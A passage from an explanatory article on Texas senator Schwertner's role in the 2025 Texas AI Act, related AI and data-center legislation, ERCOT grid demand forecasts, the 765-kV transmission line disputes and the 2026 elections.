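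The bill's official statement of intent is weak evidence of Schwertner's own views. It warns that AI systems may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions", but it contains no quotation from him. The Senate Research Center printed it under a standard heading, "Author's / Sponsor's Statement of Intent", a week after the bill arrived from the House. The statement draws on the work of two House committees and was reused in the analysis of Campbell's substitute.

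His three amendments are better evidence of his views. All of them limited the bill. One ruled out new constitutional rights, and two reduced what public bodies had to do. They fit a cautious approach to new regulation, although sponsors sometimes offer amendments for colleagues or agencies as part of a deal.

The act is about misuse, discrimination, privacy and fraud. It does not require developers of the most powerful models to test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or show that they can keep a system under control. A company whose model accidentally caused a disaster might not have violated any of the act's bans.

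### Too heavy or too weak

The Texas Civil Justice League (TCJL), which works to limit lawsuits against companies, made the most detailed business criticism of the bill. It argued that the bill exposed every employer that uses AI to investigations and cumulative penalties, even in industries that already had strict rules. It also warned that a Texas business could be punished for a foreign developer's product and be unable to recover the money, because Texas courts might lack power over the developer.

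TCJL was most worried about the attorney general. It wanted an agency to write clear rules after consulting businesses, but expected an ambitious politician to file "one-off lawsuits" instead. For example, it said, if an employer used AI to reject an applicant for belonging to some group, the attorney general might call this a violation of the applicant's freedom of speech.

That example is weaker than it sounds, because the First Amendment generally does not restrict private employers, the discrimination ban covers only conduct that other laws already forbid, and the first of Schwertner's amendments to the bill rules out new constitutional rights. The 60-day period and the defenses also reduce the risk of a surprise penalty. But the complaint about rules is fair, because no agency can issue binding guidance on what the bans mean, so companies will have to learn from court cases. TCJL acknowledged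 that the bill had become much more specific since the first draft.

NY1 (2025) reported that other critics worried the bill would hold Texas companies back in competition with China. Capriglione called it "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and risk. The testing program was part of his answer.

Critics' main objection is that the law misses most of the harm AI is likely to do. A lender's or landlord's system can reject far more Black applicants than white ones without anybody intending it. Under the act, such an unequal effect on different groups, called a **disparate impact**, is not enough by itself to prove discrimination. People harmed by a system also cannot sue under the act, and a company that fixes its violation within 60 days pays nothing. According to Legiplex's *Texas House Bill HB149* (2025), supporters of local control objected that cities can no longer set their own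 AI rules.

The case for the intent standard is that it punishes deliberate wrongdoing without making companies liable for every statistical difference. Existing civil rights laws still apply, and some allow claims based on disparate impact. This argument is reasonable for employment, where such laws are well developed. It is less convincing when victims cannot practically find out that an AI system made the decision, since the act does not require most companies to disclose it.

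The House text already exempted insurers from the discrimination section, though TCJL credited the Senate with that exemption. The Senate added only the rule for banks, which falls short of a full exemption because a bank must comply with all state and federal banking laws to benefit.

### Other AI bills in 2025

The committee's other significant AI bill was Senate Bill 1964, by Republican senator Tan Parker, which covers how state and local governments use AI and manage data. It took effect on 1 September 2025, four months before the AI Act. It requires an ethics code for government AI and minimum standards for systems that play a major part in decisions about people. It is more of a management law than the AI Act, which mostly lists things that agencies and companies may not do.

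Schwertner also wrote his own AI law that year, Senate Bill 815. It concerns utilization review, in which a health insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. The reviewer cannot use an automated system to make any part of a decision to deny care, but insurers can still use AI for administrative work and to detect fraud. The law took effect in September 2025.

Senate Bill 815 is stricter than the AI Act on this point. It applies whether or not the insurer meant to harm anyone, and it requires humans to make a whole type of decision. It also protects doctors' influence over treatment, so it is hard to tell how much it reflects Schwertner's general view of AI rather than his view of insurers as a doctor.

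Other committees also handled some AI bills. The Senate approved House Bill 449, on sexually explicit deepfakes, by 31 to 0 on the same afternoon it passed the AI Act. Senator Joan Huffman carried House Bill 449.

### The law since January 2026

The act took effect on 1 January 2026, but the attorney general had until 1 September 2026 to open the complaint website. The act lets the attorney general demand information from companies only after a complaint through that site, so the full process may have been running for only a few months by December 2026. Schwertner's third amendment could delay it further if the attorney general's office did not receive specific funding.

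Enforcement is also hard to judge from outside. The act does not require the attorney general to publish complaints or warning notices, so a company can receive a notice and fix the problem without the public finding out. A small number of lawsuits could mean that companies are complying, that they are fixing violations within 60 days of a notice, or that the attorney general's office is focusing on other matters.

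The testing program should be easier to assess, because the Department of Information Resources has to tell the Legislature each year how many companies are taking part and how their systems performed. The department expected to need eight employees and about $3 million a year for technology and audits. If it or another agency put off its duties for lack of money, the agency has to disclose this in its budget request for the legislative session that begins in January 2027.

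The largest outside threat to the act has come from the federal government. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* noted that the Texas House gave its final approval while Congress was considering a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Texas Office of the Governor acknowledged in a signing message that it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say" and that states that ignored the ban could lose substantial federal money. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban from the budget bill, nine days after Abbott signed the Texas act.

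In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so overriding the Texas act would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. The order singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Texas act is a less obvious target because Capriglione had dropped most of the similar provisions before the bill reached Schwertner's committee.

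## Data centers, transmission lines and the 2026 election

The AI Act put few duties on the companies that train and run large AI systems. Those companies still needed the state's help getting electricity, because a big data center can use as much as a city. Schwertner chaired the committee for electric utilities, so he had to deal with who would supply that power, who would pay for it and whose land the transmission lines would cross.

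### Senate Bill 6

Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, the same month as the AI Act. Phil King, a Republican and the committee's vice chair, wrote it, and Schwertner was a coauthor. (His 2023 proposal for state-financed gas plants had the same number but is a different bill.)

The act sets rules for new large loads on the ERCOT grid. Blockspace's *ERCOT confronts AI boom with grid overhaul in 2026* puts the threshold at 75 megawatts, roughly what 19,000 Texas homes use on a hot afternoon. Factories and bitcoin miners can be that large, but most applicants are data centers.

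A developer may ask several utilities for power and then build in only one place, or nowhere. If a utility has built lines and substations for a data center that never opens, its other customers can end up paying for them. The act therefore requires applicants to pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection, show that they control the site, provide financial security and disclose whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas. They must also contribute to the utility's cost of connecting them, according to ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026). The Public Utility Commission sets the details.

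The emergency rules reflect the 2021 blackouts, when utilities cut off homes for days. Large loads that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when ERCOT orders outages. Before ordering outages, ERCOT can tell a site with enough backup generation to run its generators or use less power. Certain critical customers are exempt from disconnection.

Another rule covers data centers that want to set up beside an existing power plant and take its output directly, which could remove the plant from the public supply when the grid needs it. Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, told the committee in July 2026 that ERCOT and the commission were making sure such plants could still serve other customers in an emergency. According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), the restriction applies only to plants that existed before 1 September 2025, so a developer who brings a new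 plant avoids it.

### How much power the data centers will need

Nobody knows how many of the proposed data centers will open. In April 2026, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 megawatts of demand by 2032, more than four times the grid's record at the time (ERCOT, 2026). Data centers made up more than 235,000 megawatts of that, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?* Vegas said the total was probably too high, and the Public Utility Commission told ERCOT to produce a more reasonable forecast.

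ERCOT had built the forecast from figures that utilities submitted. In May, it told market participants that it had proposed two ways to adjust those figures. One was to check how many of the computing projects due to switch on by March 2026 had done so, and scale the forecast accordingly. The other was to count only projects in "Batch Zero", the first group of large loads that ERCOT will study together instead of one at a time. The Texas Tribune reported that ERCOT has withheld official forecasts while it reworks its system.

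Vegas later gave lawmakers a much lower figure, 175 gigawatts (175,000 megawatts) by 2032, according to E&E News' *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*. The grid had just set a record of 91 gigawatts.

| Figure | Date | Total | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to connect large loads | April 2026 | 410 GW | About 87% |
| Requests to connect large loads | June 2026 | 474 GW | About 90% |
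| Preliminary forecast of demand in 2032 | April 2026 | 368 GW | More than 235 GW |
| Vegas's later estimate for 2032 | Later in 2026 | 175 GW | Almost all of an increase of at least 65 GW from large projects |

The first two rows are requests, and making a request costs far less than building a data center. Vegas gave the committee the April total, and Texas Policy Research reported the June one. By late July only about 205 gigawatts had provisionally qualified for Batch Zero. The 175-gigawatt estimate is more believable than the April forecast, but it still means large projects would cause at least three quarters of the growth. Overestimating demand leads to transmission lines nobody needs, but underestimating it is also dangerous because a line usually takes longer to plan and build than a data center.

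### The committee's work between sessions

Between sessions, the lieutenant governor gives each Senate committee subjects to study, called interim charges. In the *2026 Interim Legislative Charges* (2026), Lieutenant Governor Patrick asked Schwertner's committee to study data center growth and weigh its economic benefits against its effects on landowners, water supplies and communities. He also asked the committee to review the rules under Senate Bill 6 and a plan for very large transmission lines.

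AI came at the end of the list. The committee was to monitor the AI Act, Senate Bill 1964 on government AI, and Schwertner's own Senate Bill 815 on health insurers, and recommend any needed changes. None of its charges concerned the dangers of more capable AI systems. Patrick assigned AI's effect on jobs to the Economic Development Committee and the sales tax exemption for data centers to the Finance Committee. The state expects that exemption to cost $3.3 billion in the 2028–29 budget period, up from an estimated $14.6 million in 2014–15.

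At a hearing on 1 April 2026, senators pressed the Public Utility Commission about household bills. Texas divides much of the cost of its transmission lines according to how much power customers use during the 15-minute period of highest demand in each month from June to September. A factory or data center that can predict those periods and shut down for them pays much less, and other customers pay more. Thomas Gleeson, the commission's chair, said the commission would change the method in December, as Senate Bill 6 required, but only "on the margins". Lois Kolkhorst, who had succeeded Schwertner as health chair, told him not to come back and ask for more time (Downey 2026, *The Blast*). King said that people asked senators about data centers everywhere they went (Webb 2026, *Texas regulator grilled over data center costs*).

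The commission's staff had already drafted stronger options, which K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) lists: measure use at more peaks and over longer periods, end the allowances that reduce large loads' connection costs, and make those customers pay part of the cost of upgrading the wider system. In E&E News' *Texas may overhaul power market to handle data center boom*, Gleeson also said the four-peak method will probably be dropped because most of the new construction is for large industrial and data center customers.

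Schwertner's quoted remarks from the April hearing were about another subject. ERCOT wanted to ban grid equipment from companies tied to China and other countries the state considers hostile, because someone might use the equipment to disrupt the grid remotely. According to Downey, Schwertner said the state had to decide how strict such a ban should be, and noted that China might be almost the only source of some parts.

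### The line through Burnet County

The committee's longest hearing of the year was about transmission. It began at 9 a.m. on 29 July and lasted 15 hours and 24 minutes. The Texas Senate's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) listed two charges: the state of the grid and the effect of 765-kilovolt lines on private property.

These lines would run at more than twice the voltage of the largest lines on the ERCOT grid, which would let them carry more power and lose less of it on the way. One line, Bell County East to Big Hill, would run more than 200 miles from central Texas to Schleicher County in the west. It would cross Burnet County, which borders Schwertner's home county but is in another senator's district.

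The line was mainly meant to bring power to the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region of West Texas. House Bill 5066, a 2023 law that both chambers passed almost unanimously, had required regulators to plan for the region's needs. LCRA, one of the two utilities behind the line, cites "unprecedented load growth" there on its page *Bell County East to Big Hill 765-kV Transmission Project*. Oil companies wanted to run more of their equipment on electricity. In its study, ERCOT also expected 11,695 megawatts of demand from outside the oil and gas industry. DailyTrib's *Chairman calls for a halt to controversial state transmission line project* attributes 59 percent of that to cryptocurrency, 22 percent to hydrogen production, 13 percent to other businesses and 6 percent to data centers.

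Data centers, at about 700 megawatts, were a small part of the original case for the line. They became a larger part as requests to connect them multiplied. ERCOT told the committee that it wanted a network for long-term growth in any industry.

More than 200 landowners registered to speak at the hearing, and each had two minutes. The country singer Tanya Tucker, who owns land in Burnet County, went first and sang part of one of her songs. *Lt. Gov. Patrick and Chairman Schwertner Call on PUC to Deny 765kV* (Clark, 2026), written for a landowner group that opposes the line, describes five hours of public testimony. Speakers said the utilities had given them poor notice and kept changing the routes. They also objected to a 180-day limit on the commission's review, which left them about 90 days to defend their property. The Legislature had cut that limit from 365 days, which senators at the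 hearing called a mistake.

Landowners also feared damage to farms, wildlife and hunting businesses, and some questioned whether Texas needed lines this big. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative research group, wanted the state to encourage more power plants near where electricity is used before committing to long lines. DailyTrib put the cost of the wider project at $33 billion, which customers would repay through their electricity bills.

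Oil and gas companies supported building the lines, saying West Texas already had too little power and delay could lead to rolling outages there. A lobbyist for Diamondback Energy told regulators that businesses waited more than two years for a connection and that the company was generating 80 megawatts itself to make up the shortage. ERCOT argued that one 765-kilovolt line could replace several smaller ones and take up less land in total. Katie Coleman, who spoke for manufacturers, warned that dropping the approved projects could mean redoing hundreds of studies, because each is based on the assumption that certain lines will exist.

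On 31 July Schwertner sided with the landowners. He called for "a complete overhaul" of how the commission approves lines and asked it to deny the pending applications for certificates of convenience and necessity, which utilities need before they can build. He promised the Legislature would reform the process in 2027. Patrick endorsed the request the same day, though he added many people believed the lines had to be built.

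In his statement, Schwertner addressed notice, deadlines and fair hearings. He did not dispute there that West Texas needed more power, or say how the region should manage while the utilities reapplied. The state's administrative law judges, who hear evidence in these cases and recommend a decision to the commission, agreed with him that the deadlines had not given landowners enough time.

### What the Public Utility Commission decided

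In the Burnet County case, the judges went further than Schwertner. On 20 August they recommended that the commission deny both the line and a connecting line farther west because ERCOT's plan did not show a need for them, according to San Saba News' *Oncor & LCRA Exceptions to Bell County East 765kV Proposal for Decision* (2026). The utilities, Oncor and LCRA, contested the recommendation, arguing that the 2023 law and the plan regulators had adopted under it already settled whether the lines were needed, San Saba News' *The 765kV "House of Cards"* reported.

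Eight days later, the commission unanimously approved two other lines totaling more than 400 miles, despite the calls from Schwertner and Patrick. The Texas Tribune (2026) described them as the first 765-kilovolt projects in the Permian plan to be approved. Attorney General Ken Paxton had filed a brief that morning asking the commission to wait for the Legislature. The commissioners postponed a decision on a third project, in South Texas. San Saba News' *PUC Approves Dinosaur and Drill Hole 765kV CCN Applications* (2026) noted that the Burnet County line was not on that day's agenda.

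In the latest reported step, the commission sent the Burnet County case back to the judges in late September, delaying a decision, according to DailyTrib's *Transmission line decision delayed due to remand from PUCT* (2026).

Outside the session, Schwertner could use his position as chairman to summon regulators and criticize them in public, but the vote on 28 August showed that he could not stop a permit. He would have more leverage in 2027, if he still has the chair, because the Legislature can rewrite the commission's deadlines and duties.

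### The 2026 elections

Schwertner's previous election was in 2022, when no Democrat ran and he beat a Libertarian with 71.6 percent of the vote. On 3 March 2026 he won the Republican primary with 74.7 percent against Apollo Hernandez and Larry Nance. In a Ballotpedia survey, he listed his priorities as conservative values, immigration enforcement and lower property taxes, and did not mention AI, data centers or the grid.

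Kevin Nelson and Paul Thomasson competed for the Democratic nomination. The name of Schwertner's Democratic opponent and the result of his race in the 3 November general election are unverified. His current term ends on 11 January 2027, the day before the next session begins.

Texans also elected Vikki Goodwin, a Democratic state representative from the Austin area, to succeed Patrick as lieutenant governor. Republicans kept the Senate, 19 seats to 12. Goodwin's influence over committees will depend on them because the office's greatest powers come from Senate rules, which the majority could rewrite (Rivera-Ramos, 2026, *What powers will Texas' new Democratic lieutenant governor have?*). The Texas Constitution gives the lieutenant governor a tie-breaking vote but no control of committee chairs.

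If the rules don't change, Goodwin will have the same power over chairs and bills that Patrick had. She could keep a Republican as chair of Business and Commerce or appoint someone else. Republicans let a Democratic lieutenant governor, Bob Bullock, keep his powers when they had a Senate majority in 1997. But Bullock was a veteran of the office with many Republican allies.

The majority could instead give the appointments to the president pro tempore or to a committee of senators. Schwertner's chairmanship, if he is still in the Senate, would then depend on his Republican colleagues. They may be able to make this change before Goodwin takes office, because the Senate often adopts its rules in the first few days of a session and a new lieutenant governor is normally sworn in a week after it opens.

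The Senate had not adopted its 2027 rules by early December. Legislators have been able to file bills since November, but the bills won't go to committees until the session starts. Whoever controls referrals will decide whether new AI bills go to Business and Commerce, as the AI Act did.
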